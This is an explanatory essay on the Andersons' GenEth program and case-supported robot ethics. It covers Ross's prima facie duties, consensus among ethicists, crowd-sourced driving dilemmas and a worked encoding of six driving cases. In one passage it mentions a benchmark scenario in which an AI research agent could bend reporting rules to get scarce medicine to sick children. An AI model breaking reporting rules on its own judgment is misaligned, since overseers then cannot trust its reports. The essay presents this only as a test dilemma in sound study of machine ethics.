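# GenEth and case-supported principle-based behavior: deriving a robot's ethical principle from ethicists' cases

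## What GenEth and the case-supported paradigm set out to do

GenEth is a computer program that uses ethicists' verdicts on moral dilemmas to derive a rule for ranking actions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, published it in 2014. The following year they proposed case-supported principle-based behavior (CPB), a way of using such rules to control robots. A CPB robot takes the available action that the rule ranks highest, and people can trace each part of the rule to the cases that support it.

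GenEth and the case-supported paradigm both belong to machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, described the field's aim as making the behavior of machines toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines, ethically acceptable. Computer ethics, an older subject, mostly concerns what people do with computers. The Andersons, who are married, took up machine ethics while it was still young and helped to organize its first international symposium in 2005. Buckley and Eckhardt (2010), in *The ethical robot*, put the field's age at about ten years.

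The philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designer worked out the right behavior and built it in, without giving the machine an ethical principle. An explicit ethical agent stores ethical principles and uses them to calculate what to do. The Andersons wanted the explicit kind, largely because it can cite its principle when asked to justify its actions.

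### The trouble with prohibitions

*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) objects that designers had so far dealt with ethical risk mostly by blocking unacceptable behavior in a predetermined, ad hoc way. This often restricts what a machine may do and where it can be used more than necessary. Behaving well also includes bringing about good states of affairs, and a list of forbidden acts gives a machine no reason to do so. An eldercare robot could comply with the whole list and still stay on its charger while a resident missed a dose of medicine.

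Writing down the right action for every situation in advance is no better. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, thought this extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, even for a robot with modest duties. They imagined two residents of an assisted-living home who both want the television remote, each to watch a different show. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that she saw her favorite program the day before. A programmer is unlikely to have foreseen this dispute, but the robot can resolve it by considering fairness, and could decide who gets to read a new book first in the same way.

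The Andersons defined ethics so broadly that even staying fully awake instead of going into a sleep state counts as an ethical choice, since it uses energy and shortens the machine's life. They concluded that a robot should compare all its ethically relevant actions at every moment and do the best one. The designer therefore has to supply a test of whether one action is preferable to another, for any pair the robot may face, whereas a prohibition would only need a test of whether a single action is acceptable. Nobody could list all the pairs. The Andersons thought a compact rule, which they call a principle, could replace the list because the comparison depends on a fairly small number of ethically relevant features, such as harm, benefit and respect for a person's autonomy.

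### Why several duties instead of one rule

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known candidate for a robot's principle. They put avoiding harm to humans first, obedience second and the robot's survival last. The Andersons pointed to Asimov's story *The Bicentennial Man*, in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. The Second Law makes him obey, and he cannot resist without hurting them, which the First Law forbids. Each concern is reasonable on its own, but the fixed order lets any command, even a spiteful one, outweigh the robot's survival.

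Moral philosophy has better-developed candidates. The easiest to program is hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The Andersons wrote it out as a sum over the people an action affects:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Here intensity is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure, and the machine picks the action with the highest total. They took this as proof that at least one serious ethical theory is computable, though they did not think it was the right one. The sum can favor sacrificing one person for the benefit of the majority. It also has trouble with justice, because what people deserve depends on their past actions and the sum counts only future effects.

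Immanuel Kant erred in the opposite direction by holding that some duties, such as telling the truth, have no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives the standard counterexample of a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is. Most people think it right to lie to him.

The Andersons took their alternative from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. The person ought to break it, and a utilitarian explains this by the greater good that results. Ross replied with a case in which keeping the promise and helping a stranger would produce exactly equal amounts of good. Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise, and a theory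 that counts only the good produced cannot explain why.

His own explanation is that I am under two duties, one to keep promises and one to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances one of them is more of a duty than the other. He named them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. Ross apologized for the Latin, which suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first sight. He meant something real: when I rightly break the promise, I still recognize the claim it has on me. His provisional list had these entries:

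- fidelity (keeping promises, not lying) and reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude for what others have done for us
- justice in how happiness is distributed
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others, which he thought generally more binding than beneficence

The Andersons were drawn to such a list because it can include duties about consequences as well as duties about promises, rights and what people deserve. The list can also change with the setting, since a robot that hands out medicine and a car that assists its driver need different duties.

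### The gap that a learned principle fills

A list of duties does not tell anyone what to do when two of them conflict. Ross advised studying the situation until one forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, write that Ross denied there is an algorithm for working out which duty is most stringent. Unlike a person, a robot needs a procedure for resolving such conflicts.

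According to the Andersons, defenders of the approach had left this undone and considered it intuitively obvious which duty should prevail in particular cases. But Ross wrote that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is right on the whole. He compared the verdict to a judgment of a poem's beauty, which nobody reaches by reasoning from the poem's separate merits and defects. He also held that we are certain only of the general duties, never of the verdict in a particular case.

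Ross's view leaves room for the Andersons' project, though less than their wording suggests. He denied that anyone can deduce the verdict from the duties, but a rule learned from verdicts only summarizes how competent judges balanced the duties in cases of one type, and later cases can correct it. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons credited the idea to John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed generalizing from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalization on further cases, and repeating the process. They used a machine-learning algorithm to generalize and restricted the cases to those on which ethicists agree. If Ross's skepticism is right, the balance between duties may still not be regular enough for such a summary to hold in a case that nobody has judged yet.

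In an early result, the algorithm used cases about patients who refuse medication to derive the principle that a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Any failure to prevent harm is enough to justify a challenge, while a loss of benefit has to be severe. This agrees with Ross's view that non-maleficence is generally a stricter duty than beneficence, and adds a threshold that a robot can apply.

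Other researchers were using only one half of this combination. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, and Bruce McLaren built a system that retrieves past cases and principles relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics but makes no judgment of its own. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues worked on logics of obligation, which in the Andersons' view provide a way of reasoning but don't specify which principles to reason from. The Andersons worked from cases, as Guarini and McLaren did, but wanted to derive an explicit rule from them.

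### A tool for ethicists and a way to run a robot

GenEth is software for ethicists and does not involve a robot. It is easy to confuse with CPB because Anderson and Anderson described both in largely the same words. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) calls the program a general ethical dilemma analyzer. The ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then adds example cases with the preferable action marked, and the program updates its principle as it receives them. Someone could use GenEth just to find out what a group of ethicists is committed to, or where exactly they disagree.

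CPB is a design for a robot that chooses its next action by a principle that a learning program has abstracted from cases. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, called such a machine a value-driven agent (VDA). The Andersons use GenEth to obtain the principle.

They divided CPB into four parts. The requirements, which must be in place first, are an ethical theory (theirs is Ross's), a format for writing dilemmas as numbers, a list of the robot's ethically significant actions, and a set of cases with agreed answers. The methods, which include GenEth, are the procedures for turning those cases into a principle.

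In the implementation, whenever the robot has to choose, it works out how far each possible action would currently satisfy or violate each duty, sorts the actions by the principle, and takes any action from the top group. The chosen action is a high-level goal, such as reminding a patient. The robot carries it out through smaller steps, such as crossing the room, that the designers treat as having no ethical significance of their own.

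In the last part, evaluation, the Andersons assess the principle with an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the action the principle favors with the one an ethicist picks in the same dilemma.

### The line of work, 2004 to 2018

The earliest project on the Andersons' Machine Ethics website is Jeremy, from 2004. Next, *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presented a medical adviser that learned a principle for one type of dilemma facing healthcare workers. In 2010 the Andersons put a principle about medication reminders into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and described it as the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

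GenEth followed at the 2014 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and the CPB proposal at an AAAI workshop in 2015. The roboticist Vincent Berenz then joined the Andersons to work on the eldercare robot. *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), presented at a workshop in San Francisco in February 2017, described the simulated version. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) described a physical one and appeared online in October 2018 and in print in 2019. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2018), a longer account of the analyzer, came out in the robotics journal *Paladyn* in November 2018. In December 2018 the logician Beishui Liao and the Andersons released a paper on getting such a robot to justify its choices through formal argumentation, a branch of logic that represents reasons and the conflicts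 between them.

### Transparency and generality

One of the two aims of these papers is transparency, meaning that the robot's ethics takes the form of explicit rules which people can read and trace to cases. A principle consists of clauses joined by "or", each a short list of conditions, and an engineer or ethicist can check them before anyone switches the robot on. In the 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson called principles "centralized, extensible, and auditable". They also expected the rules to be useful after the robot had acted, because someone could look up the clause that favored the action, find the cases that gave rise to the clause, and defend the action by analogy with them.

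Readable rules alone do not enable a robot to explain its actions. In December 2018, Liao and colleagues acknowledged that the agent could not explain why it took an action, because much of the knowledge behind its choices was still implicit.

GenEth is meant to be general, so it has no duties built in. Anderson and colleagues had based their medical adviser on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, which tied it to medicine. According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth starts with no information about which features matter in a domain, to what degrees they can be present, or which duties follow from them; the ethicist supplies these as the cases require. The same program should then work for both medication reminders and a car that may have to take over from its driver.

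GenEth records cases in the same format in every domain. To minimize bias, the Andersons committed themselves only to this format, but it involves substantial philosophical assumptions. One is that a moral choice can be treated as a comparison between two actions. Another is that all that matters in the comparison is how far each action satisfies or violates each of several duties.

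## Choosing a domain where ethicists agree

To derive a principle from cases, someone must first choose the cases and decide whose verdicts to trust. The Andersons' Machine Ethics website lists four steps, the first of which is to find cases in which there is general agreement about the preferable action. The later steps all build on those verdicts, so a mistake in the first step affects how the robot behaves.

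### The argument from consensus

Anderson and Anderson opened their 2014 paper by arguing that in many particular dilemmas ethicists agree on what is relevant and on what to do, a claim they thought most ethicists would accept. They were answering the objection that value judgments are relative to a society or an individual, so that no action is ethically correct. They admitted that some domains have no such consensus, but they expected one to emerge in many of the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, such as eldercare, assisted driving, and search and rescue. They thought this because people agree more easily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. They held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

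The argument does not require ethicists to share a moral theory. In a 2015 scenario by Anderson and Anderson, an eldercare robot is making its rounds when a resident in distress asks it to fetch a nurse. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree, for different reasons, that the robot should go.

The argument depends heavily on the comparison between machines and people, and the Andersons offered no data for it. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview in the philosophy journal *Conatus*, suggests a reason to believe it. Susan Anderson said that we need not worry about respecting the autonomy of machines that exist to serve us, and Michael Anderson explained a robot's duty to maintain itself as a way of staying able to help its user. If the machine has no interests of its own, nobody has to settle how far it may favor itself or its family, which is a large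 part of what people argue about in ethics. There can still be conflicts among the people it serves, and between what a person wants and what is good for them.

Newer evidence shows that a dilemma can still be hard when a machine makes the decision. *MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning in language models on 1,000 scenarios, with scoring criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In about 41% of the scenarios, an AI acts on its own. In one of these, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The criteria assess the quality of the reasoning and leave the verdict open, because the researchers thought such dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. As a check, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion in each of 30 cases, and a second group argued for the other. Their arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average,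 a difference that was not statistically significant.

This shows that experts can defend either side well, but not how many would choose each side. The researchers also picked ambiguous scenarios on purpose, just as the Andersons looked for ones on which ethicists agree, so we can't use either selection to estimate what share of a working robot's decisions would be contested.

### Finding out what a disagreement is about

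According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth is also useful when ethicists disagree, because it shows exactly what they disagree about. They may differ on which features are relevant, the degree to which each is present, or how much weight each should have.

For years, the Andersons used a dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment recommended by a health care worker. The worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. The Andersons scored each option on three duties (respect for autonomy, preventing harm, and doing good) from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

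Two ethicists might give opposite answers about the same patient for any of three reasons. They may disagree about which features matter, as when only one counts the burden on the patient's family. They may both look only at the three duties but score them differently, as when one thinks that accepting the patient's refusal would mean a severe loss of benefit (−2) and the other thinks the loss would be modest (−1). That difference alone can reverse the verdict, since under the Andersons' learned principle only a severe loss of benefit justifies a challenge when no harm is at stake. Or they may agree on every score, but one cares more about autonomy.

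A dispute about the size of a benefit may really be a medical question that a doctor can answer. A dispute about how much weight each duty deserves is harder, and GenEth cannot settle it. The program treats two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts as a contradiction. To keep both verdicts, the ethicist has to find a further feature or a finer difference of degree that separates the cases. Two people who only weigh the duties differently have no such distinction to report. They could still invent one to remove the contradiction, so identifying the source of the dispute depends on their honesty.

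Three researchers had a disagreement of this sort when scoring dilemmas for *ABHBench* (2026), which tests how AI models decide in conflicts between humans and androids. They independently rated 63 options in 30 scenarios as −1, 0 or +1 on each of three dimensions. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.94 for harmlessness and 0.80 for obedience. Much of the disagreement about obedience concerned actions that nobody had ordered or forbidden. One rater scored an android named Kara as disobedient for protective actions such as escaping through a window, because these defied her owner's authority. Another pointed out that the owner was attacking and had given no command, so the score should be 0. They resolved this by agreeing that obedience covers only explicit commands and clear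 legal norms.

This is the kind of discussion the Andersons hoped for, and it worked. It also shows that the lines between their categories can be unclear, because an apparent disagreement about degree turned out to be about what the word "obedience" means.

People can also agree on a case's features and still disagree about the verdict. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what was good for the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less on which action was preferable (0.32 to 0.36), even with the consequences written out. Benefit to one person is only one feature, so this doesn't prove that the annotators disagreed because they weighed features differently, but it does count against assuming that people who agree about the facts of a case will also agree about what to do.

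### Whose agreement, and how much of it

The Andersons wanted the verdicts to come from applied ethicists who know the domain. Michael Anderson argued in *Towards Moral Machines* that ethics has experts, like any other academic discipline, and that people overlook this because they make ethical decisions every day. He said the intuitive approach most people take is partial and inconsistent, and misses many relevant factors.

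A designer must still decide which ethicists to invite. *MoReBench* required a PhD relating to moral philosophy or equivalent experience, and 83% of its experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, raise the more basic worry that relying on philosophers alone risks a "tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers may have more refined intuitions than other people, but their backgrounds and life experience can be highly unusual, and there is evidence that the wording of a question sways them too.

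The Andersons also did not specify how many ethicists make a consensus. In their 2014 walkthrough of GenEth, a single ethicist enters the cases, and the verdicts are assumed to reflect a wider consensus. When they tested the finished principles on five ethicists, they took a majority on every question as showing a consensus. Accepting a bare majority would override dissenters and leave very few cases counted as contested, while requiring unanimity could leave too few cases to learn from. They considered attaching a degree of certainty to each clause of a principle, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its cases, but GenEth as published does not do this. A three-to-two verdict would therefore shape the principle as much as a unanimous one.

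It is also hard to know in advance where ethicists will agree. Susan Anderson said in 2021 that they had started with treatment refusal because the ethics there is clear, yet it was the most contested of the four domains in the test with five ethicists. Physicians seem to find such questions easier. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a panel of physicians reached a kappa of 0.77 on 44 cases, seven of which concerned treatment refusal. These findings are compatible because agreement depends on the particular case. People may almost all agree about a patient who refuses a life-saving drug because of a simple misunderstanding, but disagree about one who refuses it after long thought. A designer who picks a domain because its textbook cases are clear will still encounter unclear ones.

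Even a large, well-chosen panel of ethicists could be unanimous and wrong. Savulescu and his colleagues point out that views about the subordinate role of women or the treatment of heretics once had almost universal support. They still think a widely shared intuition can justify a moral view, as long as nobody has traced it to prejudice or bias, and that it gains support if people from different cultures hold it. By that standard, agreement among ethicists with similar training is weaker evidence than agreement across traditions. The Andersons' reply to relativism does not address this problem, because experts can agree and still be wrong. I find consensus more convincing as a condition for letting a machine act at all, which the designers can revisit when opinion changes, than as evidence that a view is right.

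### When doing nothing is also a choice

The Andersons made consensus among ethicists a condition for letting machines make decisions. In 2014 they ruled out machine decisions wherever there is "genuine disagreement" among ethicists, and in 2015 wherever there is "no consensus at present". The later wording is stricter because it also excludes questions that ethicists have not yet examined, but it allows machine decisions once ethicists agree.

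A robot cannot apply this rule by itself. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Susan Anderson said that a machine never has to work out whether a situation is ethically significant, because the principle covers all its actions, however trivial. The principle also gives provisional answers about cases that no ethicist has judged. The robot will therefore rank the options in a contested case just as it would in an easy one, unless someone has given it a way to tell them apart.

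Even when ethicists disagree, a robot has to do something, and it has no neutral option. In one of the Andersons' driving cases, there is a person in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. Taking control prevents harm but violates the driver's autonomy, while not taking control respects the driver's autonomy but fails to prevent the harm. "Do not take control" has its own scores, like any other action. Ethicists agree that the system should take control here, but in a case that divided them, not taking control would mean siding with one group.

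Handing the decision to a human is often a better option when there is enough time, but it can itself be one of the disputed options. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication. The robot can accept the refusal or violate the patient's autonomy by contacting the doctor. If it contacted the doctor whenever ethicists were divided, it would settle the dispute against the patient.

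In a 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said that a machine stuck between two closely tied duties can choose either when time runs out. He recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This is sensible for a near tie, but less satisfying when half the ethicists are sure of one answer and half are sure of the other, since neither group thinks the options are equal.

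So the rule has to apply to designers, who can keep machines out of jobs where contested choices are common. The Andersons noted that people are less likely to expect a machine to work in treatment refusal, their most contested domain. Designers have less room to do this with general-purpose language models, which people already consult about personal decisions. Keeping a machine out of a job can also do harm, and the Andersons eventually changed their position because of driverless cars.

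### Experts, crowds and driverless cars

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of exploring ethical dilemmas. GenEth uses expert review, while on the Moral Machine, a website run by MIT researchers, members of the public choose who should survive when a driverless car malfunctions. The website has collected around 40 million responses, far more than any panel of ethicists could provide. These show which preferences people share around the world and which vary by region. For example, the preference for sparing the young over the old is much weaker in the mostly Asian group of countries than elsewhere.

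It is less clear how much weight the answers deserve. Yu and his colleagues caution that stated preferences often fail to match behavior, and people's wishes about these cars already conflict. In an earlier survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. But when asked how likely they were to buy one on a 100-point scale, they gave a median of 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for a car that would protect them and their families. The answers can also reflect prejudice. Smaller studies have found that people favor compatriots over foreigners and sometimes discriminate by race, which would be unacceptable as policy even if a majority supported it.

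The Andersons had long held that machines should not act autonomously where lives are at stake, because even ethicists disagree about such decisions. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson said she had come to see driverless cars differently after discussions with Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine researchers. She thought everyone agreed that causing the least harm is a central concern, and she expected that replacing human drivers would save lives. If the public would accept the cars only after having a say in how they handle the rare fatal dilemmas, she thought it worth adopting the majority's view, probably separately for each society.

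She considered this consistent with her old position, because humans would have made the rules that the cars follow. People seem to see a difference between applying moral standards and setting them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants preferred AI in a moral compliance role to AI in moral decision-making (average ratings of 46.9 and 34.5). But every robot that runs on a learned principle follows rules that came from human verdicts, so her defense would allow robots to make any contested decision that people had somehow settled beforehand. People can settle a matter by vote without reaching the consensus that her original rule required.

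Awad and colleagues, who include both Andersons, turned this into a procedure. Experts choose which features matter, the public judges dilemmas built from them, and a learning program derives a principle from the majority verdicts. Where policy experts cannot agree, citizens' preferences break the tie. The paper's example of what happens without such a tiebreaker is a German government committee on automated driving. Its members agreed to prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but wrote directly afterwards that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", so a programmer cannot tell from the rules what to do.

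To demonstrate the method, the researchers used 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, with about 15,500 responses from some 1,200 people. The majority verdicts amounted to sparing law-abiding people over lawbreakers. The respondents were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and the researchers recommend a nationally representative sample for real use. The choice of features is a bigger problem. The German rules strictly prohibit distinctions by age or gender, and the researchers call that prohibition difficult to argue against. Yet the dilemmas they borrowed vary both, and the resulting principle contains conditions on how many women, men and young people an action spares. Experts are supposed to catch this problem before the public votes.

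Savulescu and his colleagues would give the public a less direct role. They think public attitudes should count for more where disagreement is reasonable than where ethicists agree, but only as one input to a deliberation that also tests those attitudes against ethical principles. That would stop a popular prejudice from becoming policy, but somebody would have to judge which disagreements are reasonable and which preferences are prejudices, and ethicists may disagree about that too.

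## Turning a dilemma into features, duties and cases

Ethicists give their verdicts in sentences, which must be converted into numbers before GenEth can use them. The conversion is simple enough to do by hand. Anderson and Anderson use assisted driving as their example. A driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave the driver in charge.

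### From a feature to a case

The ethicist gives each feature of an action, such as harm, an integer score that is positive if the action has the feature and negative if it lacks it.

Each feature comes with a duty to maximize or minimize it. The duty value is positive if an action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates the duty. It equals the feature's score when the duty is to maximize the feature, and the negative of that score when the duty is to minimize it. For example, an action with a harm score of 2 gets −2 on the duty to minimize harm.

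An action is then just a list of duty values in a fixed order, and GenEth treats two actions with the same list as ethically equivalent. The driving dilemma has five duties, all of them duties to maximize:

1. avoiding a collision
2. keeping to the lane
3. respecting the driver's autonomy
4. obeying the speed limit
5. protecting people from imminent harm

Suppose the driver has been weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), because it keeps the car in its lane but overrides the driver. Not taking control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth subtracts the second list from the first and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). This is the positive case, in which the preferred action does more for lane-keeping, less for autonomy, and the same for everything else.

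Subtracting in the opposite order gives the negative case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). The ethicist doesn't have to make a new judgment, since if taking control is preferable to not taking control, the reverse is false. Each judgment therefore gives the learning program one example to accept and one to reject.

The program is looking for a principle that tests whether action a₁ is preferable to action a₂. Writing Δd for the difference between the two actions on duty d, the principle has this form:

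p(a₁, a₂) is true if (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ) or (another such list) or …

Each bracket is a clause, and each v is a lower bound. A clause whose only requirement is a lane-keeping difference of at least 1 would accept the weaving case, where the difference is 2, and reject its negative, where it is −2.

### The six driving cases

The Andersons encoded six cases in this way. The duty values are in the order of the list above.

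| Case | Situation | Take control | Do not take control | Preferable | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
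| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver, alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far above the speed limit with no apparent excuse | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
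| 6 | There is a person ahead, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

In Case 4, sudden braking would make the vehicle behind hit the car. Both options violate the duty to prevent a collision, but not taking control violates it more. The scores suggest that a car in control would drive on into the hay, which is the milder crash and hurts nobody.

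Some of the scores are harder to understand. Case 6 gets 0 for collision under both actions even though the car is about to hit someone, apparently because the Andersons used "collision" for damage to vehicles and counted injury under the fifth duty. But on that duty, failing to save the pedestrian scores only −1, while letting the car behind run into the driver scores −2. Few people would call the pedestrian's injury the smaller harm. These scores don't affect the verdict in either case, but they could mislead anyone who reads them as a common measure of harm.

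Taking control always scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver in charge always scores 1, so the difference is 2 or −2 in every case. The six cases therefore cannot be used to determine whether a mild intervention needs less justification than a drastic one. The dilemma includes no mild interventions, such as sounding a warning or slowing down slightly. The Andersons acknowledged that they had limited the set of actions for illustration.

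Subtraction also discards information. In Case 1, both actions take the car out of its lane and score −1 for it, while in Case 6 lane-keeping is not an issue and both score 0. The difference is 0 in both cases. Treating them alike is reasonable if only the contrast between the two actions matters, but it would be a problem if ethicists thought that a duty both actions violate should change how much the other duties count.

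### How the vocabulary grows

GenEth adds features as the ethicist enters cases. After Case 1, its features were prevention of collision, staying in lane and respect for autonomy. Case 2 added none, and Case 3 added the speed limit and imminent harm. The earlier cases received a value of zero for both new features.

The ethicist must also add a feature or widen a scale when two cases contradict each other, with identical scores but opposite verdicts.

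Cases 3 and 5 illustrate this. Suppose the ethicist had scored both speeding drivers on autonomy and the speed limit alone, with values from −1 to 1. The positive case for the hospital trip, where the car should not take control, would be (2, −2), and its negative case would be (−2, 2). The positive case for the driver without an excuse, where the car should take control, would also be (−2, 2), so the principle would have to both accept and reject the same pair of numbers.

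The ethicist can remove the contradiction either by adding prevention of harm, since delay may hurt the passenger, or by widening the speed scale to show that the second driver is going much faster. The published scores contain both differences, but the two changes lead to different answers about someone who drives extremely fast to a hospital. If only speed separates the two cases, this driver looks the same as the one without an excuse, and the car should take control. If harm to the passenger separates them, the question is still open. When GenEth detects that something is missing, the ethicist has to know what it is.

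Before Case 4, every duty value lay between −1 and 1, so differences lay between −2 and 2. For Case 4, the ethicist extended the scales for collision and imminent harm to run from −2 to 2, so differences on those duties could range from −4 to 4. On the old scale, both actions would have scored −1 for collision, even though one crash is worse than the other.

No contradiction required this wider scale, although the Andersons described wider scales as a product of contradictions. On the old scale, Case 4 would have been (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which matches no earlier case, positive or negative. It does match Case 6, but both cases have the same verdict. So the ethicist widened the scales to record a distinction that seemed real, before any verdict depended on it. This is sensible, but it makes the vocabulary depend partly on how much detail the ethicist likes to record.

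The form of the principle can expose another kind of gap. Suppose an ethicist prefers an action that does no better than the alternative on any listed duty. Every difference is then zero or negative in the positive case and zero or positive in the negative case. Because clauses contain only lower bounds, any clause that accepts the positive case also accepts the negative one. No principle can fit such a verdict until the ethicist names a feature that favors the preferred action.

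GenEth also determines whether each new duty is to maximize or minimize its feature. According to Anderson and Anderson, it infers a duty to maximize when the feature is present in the preferable action or absent in the other one, and a duty to minimize in the opposite situation. Taken literally, this rule fails when a feature first appears in the less preferable action. Keeping within the speed limit first appears in Case 3, where the preferable action is to let the driver speed, so the rule would produce a duty to minimize obedience to the speed limit. The published duty is instead to maximize it, as common sense requires, presumably because the ethicist makes the final decision.

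### Working with the program

Anderson and Anderson wrote GenEth in Allegro Common Lisp, a commercial version of the programming language Lisp, and offered it as a free download for Macs. When an ethicist enters a case, a confirmation window shows the preferable action, the features and their corresponding duties, so the ethicist can notice a duty to minimize a feature that should be maximized, or the reverse.

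GenEth's main window shows the current principle in ordinary language, with a tab for each clause. A graph below the tabs links each case to its features, each feature to its duty, and each case to the clause it satisfies. The program redraws the graph as cases are added. An ethicist who doubts a clause can follow the links back to the cases that support it. The graph comes from a triplestore, a database that stores each fact as two items joined by a named relation.

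Users can add, rename and delete features without entering a case, and can edit or delete old cases. They may need to edit old cases after widening a scale, because a score of 1 is the maximum on a scale from −1 to 1 but becomes moderate once the ethicist extends the scale to 2. The harm scores in Case 3 were still 1 and −1 after Case 4 had widened the scale, and although they may well be right, someone should check them.

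The help system suggests what type of case might refine the principle further. This is useful because ethicists tend to think of typical cases, while the most informative case may involve an unusual combination of duties. But the program can only suggest combinations of features it already has, so if nobody has mentioned the passengers' privacy, no suggestion will include it.

### Where the integers come from

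The driving paper gives the scores without defining the steps on each scale. The Andersons had been more careful with their earlier medical adviser, MedEthEx. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, gave each number a meaning for the dilemma of a patient who refuses treatment:

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
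| −2 | Likely to cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved the patient's life significantly | Not an option |
| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | Unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not an option |
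| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but doubts that the decision is fully autonomous |
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve it significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |

Two values for autonomy are missing because the dilemma always involves autonomy but never forced treatment. Health care workers using the adviser answered a series of questions about each duty, and the adviser converted their answers into a score, so they did not have to pick an integer directly.

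Definitions like these make scores easier to check, because two people who disagree can at least argue about whether a harm is severe. They also show that the steps between scores are not equal in any obvious sense. On autonomy, moving from −1 to 1 means the worker no longer presses the patient, while moving from 1 to 2 only means the worker is more confident in the patient's decision. Yet when the scores are subtracted, the first change counts exactly twice as much as the second.

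Anderson and colleagues wrote that they considered an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected, and had initially merged these into one level for each duty. They gave no formula for this. A brief severe pain and a long mild one might both score −1, and the ethicist weighs severity against duration before the program receives any numbers.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to the reliance on intuition. They quote the Andersons as saying that both the duty values and the verdicts came from ethicists' intuitions. Experiments have found that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professionals do much better. Their evidence on professionals is indirect, because the review they cite is, as they acknowledge, about whether ethicists act on their beliefs.

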